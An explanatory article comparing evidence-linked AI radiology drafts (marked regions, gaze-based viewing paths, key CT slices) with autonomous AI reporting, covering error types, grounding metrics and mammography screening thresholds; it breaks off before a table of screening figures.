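# Checking AI radiology reports with marked regions and viewing paths, compared with autonomous reporting

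## What an AI radiology report contains and what can be wrong with it

A radiology report describes in writing what a medical image shows. A radiologist, a physician who specialises in interpreting such images, examines an X-ray, a computed tomography (CT) scan or another study and writes the report for the doctor who ordered it. AI systems can now write this report from the image, usually as a draft report that a clinician must check and sign before it goes out. In autonomous reporting, the AI report goes out without a clinician reading the images. Some drafting systems also mark the place on the image that each finding refers to, and their developers argue that this makes a draft quick and safe to check. Whether they are right depends on what a clinician needs to see to tell if an AI report is correct.

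### The findings and the impression

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a report format that starts with the patient's details and the reason for the examination. The findings section then describes what is visible in anatomical and medical terms. The impression, which some radiologists call the conclusion, interprets the findings. It gives a specific diagnosis where possible, or a list of candidate diagnoses otherwise, and any further tests that would settle the diagnosis. For example, the findings might describe a hazy band at the base of the left lung, and the impression would call it fluid and suggest heart failure as the cause.

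Many doctors give far more attention to the impression, or conclusion, than to the findings. Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, surveyed 1,253 French physicians about CT and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reports. About 81% always read the conclusion, while about 38% always read the findings, and 55.7% copy the conclusion word for word into their own records. About 15% treat a preliminary report, written by a trainee and not yet validated by a senior radiologist, as final. Only 7.4% of the invited physicians replied, and most of those were under 35, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. Still, an error in the impression can evidently end up in other records, away from the image that would have exposed it.

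### How radiologists read an image

*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides the work of reading an image into four steps: noticing that something is there, deciding that it is abnormal, identifying the type of abnormality, and reaching a diagnosis. The later steps depend on the first, since medical knowledge can't help with an abnormality the reader never saw.

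A chest X-ray is a flat projection in which the ribs, heart, blood vessels and lungs overlap. Teachers often give students a fixed order for inspecting it. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the report-writing model GazeX, describes one such order, ABCDEF: airways, breathing (the lungs), circulation, diaphragm, external structures and foreign material. The reader inspects the upper, middle and lower zones of the lungs in turn.

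Lee and colleagues present this as what radiologists typically do. The eye-tracking research that Waite and colleagues review suggests otherwise. Experts begin with a rapid impression of the whole image, and can identify subtle abnormalities on an X-ray shown for only a quarter of a second. They then look more closely at suspicious places, along a path that depends on the image rather than a set plan. Their eyes make fewer stops than novices' eyes and cover less of the image. Students who learned a fixed order inspected more of the image but interpreted it no better than untrained students. In one early experiment, the only reader with a reproducible path failed to report findings that the less consistent readers caught.

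A radiologist reads a CT scan by scrolling through a stack of cross-sections, often hundreds or thousands of them. A nodule (a small round lump) pops into view and vanishes, while blood vessels seem to slide from slice to slice. The review *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* describes two habits among people searching chest CTs for nodules. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one quarter of the lungs and scroll quickly through its whole depth before moving to the next quarter. "Scanners" search each slice widely before going deeper. In the experiment that named them, drillers found 60% of the nodules and scanners 48%, though the drillers also tended to have more experience. Neither group looked directly at everything, and peripheral vision covers the rest. Of two studies that Waite and colleagues cite, one found that readers looked directly at 69% of the lung tissue and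 the other found 26.7%, a gap that may come from different definitions of "directly".

A fair comparison with AI has to allow for radiologists' own mistakes. Waite and colleagues give an error rate of about 4% in ordinary practice, where many images are normal, and about 33% among abnormal images. They sort missed abnormalities by where and how long the reader looked. The reader may never look at the abnormality, look too briefly, or look long enough but dismiss it, so looking at an area doesn't prove that the reader recognised what was there.

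### How a model writes a report

Most report-writing systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. In outline, a network called the image encoder converts the image into a series of numerical vectors, or visual tokens. A language model then generates the report one word or part of a word at a time, based on the visual tokens, any written input and the words generated so far. Developers train the system on large collections of images paired with radiologists' reports. Some models also output coordinates that link a phrase to a region of the image, which researchers call grounding.

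*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) states that chest X-rays suit this method better than CT because they are two-dimensional and large public collections of them exist. A single CT volume yields thousands of visual tokens.

The language model also learns what reports usually contain, and it can write a plausible sentence that has little to do with the image. In an example from Corbière and colleagues, Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 84% of the scans in one test collection, including 86% of those where the radiologist's report described a prostate. Another model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, in 57% of the chest scans where the radiologist had reported it and in 49% of those where the radiologist had not. Both models write fluent sentences, so a reader cannot spot these errors from the wording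 alone.

### From marking a region to reporting alone

Drafting a report is one of several levels of AI involvement. At the lowest level, called computer-aided detection, the software marks a region for the radiologist to look at but does not rate how suspicious it is. A current example is DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September 2026 to detect and localise suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Computer-aided diagnosis also assigns a level of suspicion or a category, such as "mass" or "calcification". Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, places almost all modern breast AI at this level.

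At the next degree, the AI drafts the report. The company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes a system that uses the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's history and old reports to produce a draft for the radiologist to review, edit and approve. The FDA has not cleared it, and the company offers it for investigational use only. Drafting changes the radiologist's task more than the two lower degrees do, because the AI's sentences stay in the report unless someone changes them. With marks, the radiologist still writes every sentence.

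Autonomous reporting gives AI the largest role, and Vara has European certification for it on screening mammograms that its software classes as normal. The American College of Radiology is more cautious. In a separate practice parameter on imaging AI, it advises practices not to store or pass on AI output until a physician or other qualified user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process, and it recommends that only people who can judge whether the output is true use the technology.

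### Four kinds of error

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. Her chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, severe pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), a small pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) on the left, and a small pneumothorax (air in that same space, which can collapse the lung) at the top of the right lung. An AI system produces this invented draft:

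> The heart is enlarged. There is mild pulmonary oedema. There is a small right pleural effusion. There is a 1 cm nodule in the left upper lung.

The opening sentence is correct. The rest of the draft contains one error of each main kind.

| Error | Meaning | In this draft |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | An abnormality that the report states and the patient does not have | The nodule, which is only the shadow of a rib crossing a blood vessel |
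| Omission | An abnormality that is present in the image and absent from the report | The pneumothorax |
| Wrong location | A real abnormality in the wrong place | The effusion, which is on the left |
| Wrong severity | A real abnormality with the wrong grade | The oedema, which is severe |

Researchers also use longer lists of errors. *ReXErr* (2024) cites a widely used scheme that adds two errors about change over time: mentioning a comparison with an earlier examination that is not in the radiologist's report, and leaving out a real change. It also notes that report-writing models make a different mix of mistakes from clinicians. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology* (2023) supports this, finding that the cases with errors in the AI reports only partly overlapped with those with errors in the original human reports. A reviewer's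 experience of colleagues' mistakes may therefore be an imperfect guide to where a model will make them.

How much an error matters depends on the patient. Calcium in the aorta is expected at 75 but may call for action at 25. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a scoring method for AI chest X-ray reports, gives an urgent finding such as a tension pneumothorax a weight of 1, a nodule 0.5, and age-related wear in the spine 0. Its rules treat naming the wrong lung as a significant error and confusing two positions within the same lobe as negligible. They count writing "small" for "large" but not "small" for "tiny". Radiologists often disagree about such judgements. When Corbière and colleagues had pairs of radiologists check 300 CT reports with planted errors, the pairs agreed fairly well on the number of errors (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on the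 number of significant ones (0.40).

The same team measured how often current models make errors, using software that compares each AI report with the radiologist's, finding by finding. On a large collection of emergency and inpatient chest X-rays, the best of ten models averaged 2.08 significant errors per report, where the radiologists' reports held 2.9 significant findings on average. For comparison, a fixed text telling every patient that everything was normal averaged 2.53 errors. On CT, models did worse than the fixed text in 38 of 41 tests, each of one model on one dataset. The fixed text omits findings but contains no false ones, so a model beats it only by adding more correct findings than false ones, and most CT models added more false ones.

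These counts are probably somewhat high. Radiologists who audited the software downgraded about a quarter of the errors it had rated significant, and some "false" findings may be real ones that the original radiologist left out. Even so, on two of the CT collections, the most favourable model would match the fixed text only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported claims were not counted as errors.

### What a marked region could expose

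A marked region is a box or outline on the image that shows where a reported finding supposedly is. The invented draft would have one for each abnormality.

The nodule is the easiest error to catch, because its box marks a spot in the left upper lung where a careful reader will find a rib and a vessel instead. The reader also has a good chance of catching the misplaced effusion. If the box is over the left lung while the text places the effusion on the right, the two conflict. If the box is also on the right, the reader will find no fluid there and know that the sentence is wrong, but won't yet know that the fluid is on the left.

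A box is less useful for checking the oedema. The fluid spreads through both lungs, so the box would cover most of the image. The box also doesn't indicate severity, which the reader has to judge much as they would without it.

The draft doesn't mention the pneumothorax, so no box marks it. A clinician who checks only the marked regions will confirm or correct everything in the draft and still sign a report that omits the most urgent finding on the image. The boxes might make this more likely, because radiologists who have found one abnormality sometimes miss the next. Waite and colleagues list this effect, called "satisfaction of search", among the causes of missed diagnoses.

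### Sensitivity, specificity and automation bias

Studies of AI in radiology usually report sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom a reader or system correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the reader or system correctly clears. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations for clinically significant cancer. With AI help, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Both measures improved in this study, but often one improves at the other's expense, because a reader who calls more images abnormal catches more disease and raises more false alarms.

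Omissions lower sensitivity and false findings lower specificity. The other two kinds of error can go uncounted in both measures. If a study records only whether the report mentions an effusion, the invented draft is counted as correct even though it puts the fluid on the wrong side.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In a mammography experiment that the same review describes, trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience generally gives some protection, but experts were as susceptible as trainees when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding that the reader had correctly identified. A radiologist is in a similar position after half-noticing the pneumothorax and then reading a draft that does not mention it.

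## The case for reports that show the evidence for each finding

Evidence-linked reports are drafts that tie each finding to something the reader can inspect in the image. A box on the false nodule in the invented draft, for example, gives the radiologist one spot to check instead of the whole upper lung. Developers base much of their case for these reports on this smaller search area.

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) argue in *MAIRA-2* that a useful draft report must be at least as good as the radiologist's own and easy to verify. They introduced what they believe was the first model to write the whole findings section of a chest X-ray report and mark findings with boxes, which they hypothesize will help with verification. They cite research with radiologists and other clinicians on when a box would help. Radiologists can usually find an abnormality from a phrase such as "left lung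 consolidation", but this is harder when the abnormality is small or hidden, like a mass behind the heart, when the imaging is more complex, or when the reader is working outside their own specialty. Boxes might also help patients and doctors who are not radiologists. By this account, an experienced chest radiologist checking an ordinary X-ray has the least to gain.

The argument also covers areas that the draft does not mention. Lee and colleagues point out that radiologists inspect many normal areas without writing about them, so a report alone doesn't show whether anyone checked the bases of the lungs, for example. Their model, GazeX, therefore also outputs a viewing path, the ordered sequence of image areas that represents its inspection. A clinician could follow the path, notice a gap and look there. Lee and colleagues contrast this with autonomous reporting, arguing that the boxes and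 paths, which they call "verifiable evidence artifacts", make human checking efficient and collaboration with AI safe. They also argue that a model trained on several radiologists' eye movements can direct an uncertain reader to places that colleagues would have examined. In one of their cases, only one of five radiologists reported an opacity behind the heart, and GazeX marked that area too.

This argument holds only if the box is in the right place when the finding is real, and the path includes areas with no findings in the draft. Whether both conditions are met depends partly on how the systems produce their boxes and paths.

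### How a model attaches a box to a sentence

Bannur and colleagues use "grounded report" to mean a report whose findings section is a series of short statements, each covering at most one finding. A statement can have one box, several or none. Statements of absence ("no pneumothorax"), statements of normality ("lungs are clear") and findings without a specific place ("diffuse opacity") need no box. So if a draft wrongly states that there is no pneumothorax, the reader has no marked region to check.

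Real reports rarely come in this form, so the team used the language model GPT-4 to split them into single-finding sentences and remove speculation and interpretation. This removed more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia, because pneumonia is a diagnosis that radiologists infer from an opacity. Grounding therefore covers the findings but not the impression, which is the part of the report that most of the French physicians surveyed by Kassab and colleagues always read.

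MAIRA-2 produces sentences and boxes in one stream of output. An image encoder cuts the X-ray into 1,369 patches and converts each into a visual token. The language model then writes a sentence and, if the finding can be located on the image, adds four tokens that give the box's coordinates on a 100-by-100 grid. For a box with its top left corner 12% across the image and 34% down, and its bottom right corner 56% across and 78% down, the model outputs 12, 34, 56 and 78, using separate sets of tokens for horizontal and vertical positions. The model in *RadSight* (2026) instead writes decimal fractions, four for a box on an X-ray and six for a three-dimensional box in a CT scan.

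The model learns coordinates the same way it learns words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training makes the token in the reference report more likely. This procedure does not account for distance, so a coordinate that is slightly off gets no particular credit. MAIRA-2 was trained on about 511,000 examples, 14% of which were reports with boxes.

The box comes after the sentence. By the time MAIRA-2 produces the coordinates, it has already stated the finding, and the coordinates answer the question of where the finding is, not whether it exists. (Whether a box reflects what the model used to reach the finding, which researchers call faithfulness, is a separate matter.)

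The people who draw the training boxes work in the same order. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of 4,555 chest X-ray studies from a Spanish hospital, with 7,037 sentences describing abnormalities. Fourteen radiologists took part, with two independently reading each sentence and then drawing tight boxes around the places where they could see the finding. They were told to draw no boxes if these would cover more than half the image. No box was drawn for 11.7% of the abnormal findings, mostly diffuse or general ones such as low bone density or over-inflated lungs. The severe pulmonary oedema in the invented example might well have been one of these.

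### How researchers score a box

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 50 pixels to the right of the other, share a strip of 50 by 100 pixels, or 5,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33. If the second box also moves down by 50 pixels, the shared area shrinks to 2,500 pixels and the IoU falls to 0.14. The score drops quickly, even though a person glancing at the first pair would probably say both boxes mark the same thing.

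A low score can also come from a box that is too large. *RadSight* gives an example in which the reference box for a pneumothorax covers about 2% of the image. The paper's own model closely matched the reference box, with an IoU of about 0.83. Another model, Hulu-Med, drew a box that contained the whole pneumothorax but covered 32% of the image, for an IoU of about 0.06. A reader using that box would still have to search about a third of the X-ray.

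An IoU of about 0.5 may be as high as a model can realistically score, because radiologists' own boxes differ. In PadChest-GR, where a second radiologist's boxes were available, their median IoU with the official ones was 0.530. Two 100-pixel square boxes have that IoU when one is shifted sideways by about 31 pixels. Some of the disagreement is a matter of style, since one radiologist may draw several small boxes over a patchy abnormality and another may draw a single large one.

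Bannur and colleagues used a more lenient rule for MAIRA-2. They accepted the boxes of a generated sentence if at least half of their area lay inside the reference boxes, so the shifted pair above would just pass. They also used a language model to judge whether each generated sentence followed from the radiologist's report. The results on two collections were:

| Measure | US hospitals | PadChest-GR |
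|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences that followed from the radiologist's report | over 70% | 56% |
| Correct sentences with boxes whose boxes were also correct | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| All sentences with boxes in which both text and box were correct | 33.5% | 37.1% |

The last row matters most to someone checking a draft. MAIRA-2 often drew boxes for sentences that were wrong, so a box is no sign that the finding is real. This doesn't refute the developers' argument, which depends on the reader looking inside the box and seeing that the finding isn't there, but it means the reader has to look every time.

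The automatic judge counted partly correct sentences as wrong. A thoracic radiologist who reviewed 20 random drafts accepted 123 of 135 sentences unchanged and judged most of the errors minor. But 15 of the 25 corrections added something that MAIRA-2 had left out, so the most common error was omission, which no box can mark.

Warr, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) tried to catch errors with software instead. In *Quality Control for Radiology Report Generation Models via Auxiliary Auditing Components*, they trained a separate image classifier for each of five conditions. If the classifier detects oedema and the draft doesn't mention it, or the reverse, the system flags the draft for a person to review, so it can expose omissions. Between 72% and 80% of drafts passed the check, depending on the condition. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, was 54.3 for drafts that passed,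 compared with 46.8 for all drafts. The check barely helped for consolidation, where both the classifier and the report model performed poorly.

In *CogRad*, Khan, Maqsood and colleagues (2026) describe a report-writing system that checks its own draft by scoring each sentence against the image. If a score is too low, the system regenerates the report, up to twice. Because the check scores only sentences in the draft, it cannot detect findings that the draft omits.

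### Models that inspect a region before writing about it

Newer systems try to make inspection part of generating the report. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such system, ARIVE, in November 2026. The model first surveys the whole X-ray, then outputs a box around an anatomical region, such as the outline of the heart. The software crops that region, encodes it separately and feeds it back to the model, which writes an interpretation and either selects another region or ends the inspection and writes the report. A clinician can read the whole sequence. In one of the published cases, the report wrongly described a mildly enlarged heart, and the reader could trace the claim to an earlier step and the heart region displayed with it.

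ARIVE marks a region before making a statement about it, whereas MAIRA-2 does the reverse. But ARIVE's training data started from the finished statements. Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite radiologists' reports as 159,416 step-by-step inspections, adding boxes only where the original report mentioned the anatomy. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar shortcut. To create training examples, it gives a model the image, the question and the correct answer, with instructions to write an account of the search that should "read like a radiologist's internal monologue". In both cases, the model being trained learns from searches written after the answer was known. Huang and colleagues warn against treating ARIVE's sequences as faithful reconstructions of radiologists' thinking.

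This limits what the sequence can show about coverage. ARIVE's training inspections average 5.75 boxed regions out of a possible 29, chosen because the report mentioned them. Only about 2.8% of the training boxes were for the upper and middle lung zones and the very top of the lungs. ARIVE scored correspondingly low, 0.226 out of 1, at selecting the right upper lung zone when it should, and the invented patient's pneumothorax was in that zone.

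Huang and colleagues also found that better boxes don't guarantee better reports. They trained ARIVE partly by rewarding it for correct regions and for correct findings. When they removed the reward for correct findings in the final report, the average IoU rose from 0.474 to 0.493, but the accuracy of the findings fell from 0.505 to 0.463. A developer who reports only box scores can therefore miss a decline in the accuracy of the findings.

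A radiologist graded reports for 100 cases without knowing the source of each report. Half of ARIVE's reports needed at most minor edits, compared with 56% of those from Qwen3.5, a much larger general-purpose model, and 81% of the original radiologists' reports. But ARIVE made only 66 unsupported observations, meaning ones absent from the reference reports, compared with 216 for Qwen3.5. Fewer false findings would make a draft quicker to check even without marked regions. One radiologist who reviewed 100 ARIVE reports found errors in 11 with the inspection sequence and in 8 without it.

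### Key slices for CT

A CT scan can have hundreds of cross-sections, so a reader checking a finding needs to know which one to open as well as where to look on it. Radiologists often cite slice numbers in their reports for this reason. *Radiologist Copilot* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the practice with a system that combines several existing tools. Segmentation software outlines the organ and any lesion in it. A vision-language model describes the region, and a language model picks a template and writes the findings and impression. The system then attaches three key slices to the report.

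The slices shown are always the central three of the largest lesion that the segmentation software found, or of the organ if it found none. This lets the reader quickly confirm the main abnormality, provided the software outlined it. The slices are chosen for the whole report and not for each sentence, so if the draft describes two lesions at different levels, the smaller one may not appear. If the software missed the only lesion, the reader sees the middle of the organ, which could look normal.

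Yu and colleagues tested the system on liver reports from 367 CT scans. It scored 0.438 on GREEN, which weighs correct findings against clinically significant errors. The best vision-language model tested that writes a report in one pass scored 0.216. These tests used automatic methods to score the text and the software's workflow, and no clinician judged whether the three slices helped.

Radiologists' eye movements could provide a better rule for choosing CT slices. *XGLASS* (2026) helps choose them using eye movements recorded on chest X-rays. For each type of finding, the paper compares how radiologists' gaze was distributed from the top of the chest to the bottom on X-rays and on CT. The correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.96, though each was based on only 6 to 23 CT cases. The result is useful because vertical position determines the slice. But it describes where a type of disease usually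 draws radiologists' attention, which may not be where a particular patient's lesion is.

A full viewing path through a CT scan is harder to predict. *CT-ScanGaze* (2025) trained a model on recordings from two radiologists. Its predicted gaze maps had a correlation of 0.17 with the real ones, the highest of the five models compared.

### From eye movements to boxes in GazeX

For chest X-rays, researchers have much more eye-tracking data. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), five chest radiologists dictated reports while a camera recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second. Speech software attached a time to every word. All five read the same 59 X-rays in a first phase and the same 50 in a second, and each then read about 500 different ones. After poor recordings were removed, 3,032 recordings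 of 2,616 X-rays remained. The aim was to collect the locations of abnormalities with little extra work, since radiologists dictate reports anyway and wouldn't have to draw boxes.

Lee and colleagues turned these recordings into training data for GazeX. For example, a radiologist might say "left basilar opacity" (a hazy area at the base of the left lung) 14 seconds into a reading.

1. The software takes every point on which the gaze rested during the preceding 2.5 seconds, from 11.5 to 14 seconds.
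2. It draws a soft round spot at each point and adds the spots together into a heat map.
3. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones. If the radiologist looked at the left base and then compared it with the right, there may be two clusters.
4. For each cluster the software calculates a centroid, which is the average position weighted by intensity, and a box around the brightest fifth of the pixels.
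5. It places the clusters on the X-ray in the order in which the radiologist looked at them, one per frame, and adds a frame with all of them. Two clusters give three frames, which Lee and colleagues call an attention video. The videos for all the findings together form a summary of the reading.

Lee and colleagues then trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, using three modules. Fine-grained visual perception gives the model a written finding and trains it to output the clusters, centroids and boxes. Gaze trajectory mimicking uses the attention videos to train it to follow the order of inspection, both for single findings and for whole reports. Sequential dependency awareness trains it to restore the order of shuffled frames. The finished model can write findings and output a series of centroids and boxes for each. Removing any one module made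 the findings less accurate, so the gaze training seems to improve the report as well as the display.

According to the methods, GazeX learns to generate a region from a stated finding. In one test, the researchers supplied the radiologist's findings and asked only for the regions. In the other, which resembles real use, GazeX generated both, and the methods do not specify which came first. The training findings all came from radiologists who had looked at some part of the image before speaking, so the training data had no examples of a finding without a corresponding region. GazeX would probably produce a plausible region for a false finding too.

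The way GazeX's training videos were built also weakens the claim about coverage. REFLACX recorded the silent period in which radiologists first studied the image, but the videos keep only the 2.5 seconds before each mention of an abnormality. This leaves out most of the general search, including the areas that a radiologist examined and found normal. A path built from these clips resembles an illustrated list of findings more than a record of everything inspected, so a clinician could not safely infer from it that the unmentioned areas were clear.

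Gaze clusters also complicate checking which side a finding is on, because they mark where radiologists looked, which isn't always where the abnormality is. Lee and colleagues describe GazeX first marking the abnormal left base and then the matching area on the right, as radiologists do when comparing the lungs. If GazeX marked both sides for the misplaced effusion in the invented draft, the reader couldn't tell from the display which region was the comparison.

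### Whether GazeX marks the places radiologists look at

*Multimodal Learning and Cognitive Processes in Radiology* (Awasthi, 2024) describes a test in which 13 of 20 viewing paths from an earlier model, MedGaze, resembled human ones. Lee and colleagues measured the resemblance in more detail on 41 X-rays that all five radiologists had read.

Lee and colleagues first compared the radiologists' gaze paths with each other and found average correlations of 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position. They take this as evidence of consistent inspection patterns. The correlations are moderate, however, and squaring them suggests that one radiologist's path accounts for about a third of the variation in another's. That fits the eye-tracking research reviewed by Waite and colleagues, in which experts' paths depended on the image rather than a fixed routine.

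Next they compared GazeX's centroids with the radiologists', using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The ICC was 0.622 horizontally and 0.651 vertically when GazeX wrote its own findings, and 0.620 and 0.622 when it received the radiologists' findings. These values aren't directly comparable with the slightly lower ones for agreement among radiologists, which measure whole gaze paths rather than the centres of selected clusters. The test with GazeX's own findings also favours the model in two ways. It compares only findings in categories that both GazeX and the radiologist reported, which leaves out false findings and omissions. And where the numbers of centroids differ, it stretches the two sequences to bring them as close together as possible. The five radiologists also supplied the training recordings, so the result may not carry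 over to other radiologists.

GazeX's overall gaze maps scored 0.89 for similarity to those of each of two radiologists, whose maps scored 0.94 against each other. But in Lee and colleagues' own data, radiologists looked longest at the four central squares of a 16-square grid, so a model that always marked the centre of the chest might score just as high.

Researchers who predict gaze on ordinary photographs routinely check whether their model does better than one that ignores the picture, as any useful model must. *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* (2021) describes the usual control, a "centre bias" model that predicts where people will look on one picture from where they looked on all the others. Lee and colleagues don't report such a comparison in their main text.

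*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used REFLACX recordings of five radiologists reading the same 91 X-rays. It compared each radiologist's gaze map with the average of the other four and found a correlation of 0.632. When a plain outline of the lungs and the space between them replaced the radiologist's map, the correlation was 0.637, even though the outline contains no information about disease. Nearly all of the apparent agreement came from radiologists looking at the same parts of the chest on every X-ray, and after correcting for this, the correlation between radiologists fell to 0.028.

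A model that always marked the centre of the chest would therefore probably also score high on GazeX's measure, cosine similarity. If anything, it is easier to score high on cosine similarity than on correlation, because cosine similarity doesn't subtract each map's average brightness. For two equally wide round blobs, it equals exp(−d²/4σ²), where d is the distance between their centres and σ is their standard deviation. The score is 0.89 when the centres are about two thirds of σ apart. GazeX sets each blob's width from the size of its box, so larger boxes make a high score easier to get.

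The ICC values are better evidence. A model that always gave the same central point would score about zero, because its answers would never vary with the radiologists'. GazeX's regions move with the finding, though some of that movement could come from the words alone, since "left basilar opacity" already contains the location. Lee and colleagues partly address this with a version of Qwen2-VL trained on the same gaze boxes but without GazeX's other modules. Given the same written findings, it reached correlations of 0.437 and 0.370 with the radiologists' centroids, compared with 0.629 and 0.626 for GazeX. The extra training evidently improves the placement, but a baseline without access to the image would show how much of the placement depends on the X-ray.

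### How many errors remain to check

Good placement helps only if the clinician can cope with the number of errors in the draft. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy with CheXbert, a program that reads a report and records which of 14 categories, such as oedema or pleural effusion, it mentions as present. They compared GazeX's reports with radiologists' reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from a Boston hospital, and obtained an F1 score of 0.460. F1 combines false findings and omissions in one number:

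F1 = 2 × correct findings / (2 × correct findings + false findings + omissions)

If the score pools all the categories, a score of 0.460 means about 23 errors for every 10 correct findings. If false findings and omissions are equally common, 54% of the abnormalities in the drafts are false, and the drafts omit 54% of the abnormalities in the radiologists' reports. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the radiologists' reports are incomplete. But CheXbert also counts an effusion on the wrong side, or oedema of the wrong severity, as correct.

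Some other models do better. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on the same collection, MAIRA-2 had a pooled score of 0.526 and ARIVE 0.603, which correspond to about 18 and 13 errors for every 10 correct findings. At any of these rates, checking a draft involves a substantial part of the work of reading the image. Boxes could help the clinician remove false findings faster by showing where to look before deleting a sentence, but the clinician would still have to search the rest of the X-ray for omissions.

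Lee and colleagues state that they have not yet measured whether GazeX speeds up reporting or changes how often clinicians miss abnormalities or report false ones. Measuring these effects will require prospective reader studies, in which clinicians use the system. They also want to test whether the displayed evidence makes clinicians confident in the right cases. Their results so far concern the model's reports and how closely its regions match radiologists' gaze.

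## The case for letting AI report some examinations alone

Supporters of autonomous reporting question whether every examination needs a clinician, whereas evidence-linked reports keep a clinician on every examination and aim to make the checking quicker. Their main example is breast screening, where European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), although Vara says about 97% are normal. Radiologists are scarce, and guidelines now recommend screening younger and older women too. If software can pick out a large group of mammograms that almost never show cancer, radiologists could spend their time on the rest. Safety would then depend on the software's measured error rate and on continuous monitoring.

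Doctors already accept some test results from machines without checking each one. Saurabh Jha, a chest radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared chest X-rays to such tests in a debate at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). According to Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Jha called the chest X-ray a data point, like a white blood cell count. A machine produces the count, and no pathologist recounts the cells to confirm it. Jha still wants radiologists to do quality control, but not to read every image. For portable X-rays, he would limit the AI report to three items: the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax.

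The comparison with a blood count works best for narrow questions like these. A blood count is a single number, and a laboratory can test its machine at any time with a sample whose count it already knows. A chest X-ray can show dozens of abnormalities. Jha's short report resembles a blood count because it leaves out most of them, which would include a real lung nodule.

Warren Gefter, a retired head of chest radiology at the same university, argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to report chest X-rays alone. Gefter's examples included AI reports of a hip prosthesis on a chest X-ray and comparisons with earlier images that did not exist. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist whom the organisers asked to judge the debate, sided with neither speaker. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* gives Hong's conditions for autonomy: no hallucinations (statements with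 no basis in the model's input), consistent findings, and a clear legal and regulatory framework. Hong estimates that 15–20% of AI-generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements. When Hong compared four models, the rate ranged from 5% to 55% depending on the model. Hong expects developers to solve the problem soon. In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

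Most of these objections concern AI that writes full reports. Gefter made an exception for narrow tasks, such as identifying normal chest X-rays, and suggested letting AI read the findings it classifies with certainty while radiologists read the uncertain ones. Vara's mammogram product divides the work in much the same way.

### How a threshold decides who reads the mammogram

Vara's software gives each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), based on the four current images and any earlier ones. It tags an examination as normal if the score falls below a threshold, which the developers choose using past mammograms with known outcomes. In autonomous use, that tag becomes the report and no radiologist reads the images. Examinations that score above the threshold go to a radiologist.

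A higher threshold for releasing examinations without a radiologist's reading saves more work but misses more cancers. In 2019, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* measured this trade-off on 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer, which an AI system had scored from 1 to 10. Releasing every examination with a score of 5 or less would have cut the radiologists' reading by 47%, but 7% of the examinations with cancer would have been reported as normal. Releasing only those with a score of 1 or 2 would have cut the reading by 17% and missed 1% of the examinations with cancer.

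AI doesn't have to match radiologists on every mammogram to report some of them alone. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a retrospective test in which software handled the normal examinations it was confident about and assisted radiologists with the others. This combination had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.4%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist and 84.6% and 91.3% for the software on its own.

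The threshold also limits the kinds of error the AI can make. If it can only issue normal reports, it cannot report a false finding or give a wrong location or severity. It can only miss a finding, which is the kind of error that radiologists are least able to catch by checking marked regions.

### What would happen to 100,000 mammograms

The largest set of figures comes from PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites. Vara's software tagged 262,055 of the examinations (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists read those too and found 45 cancers among them. Scaled to 100,000 women, the results are:

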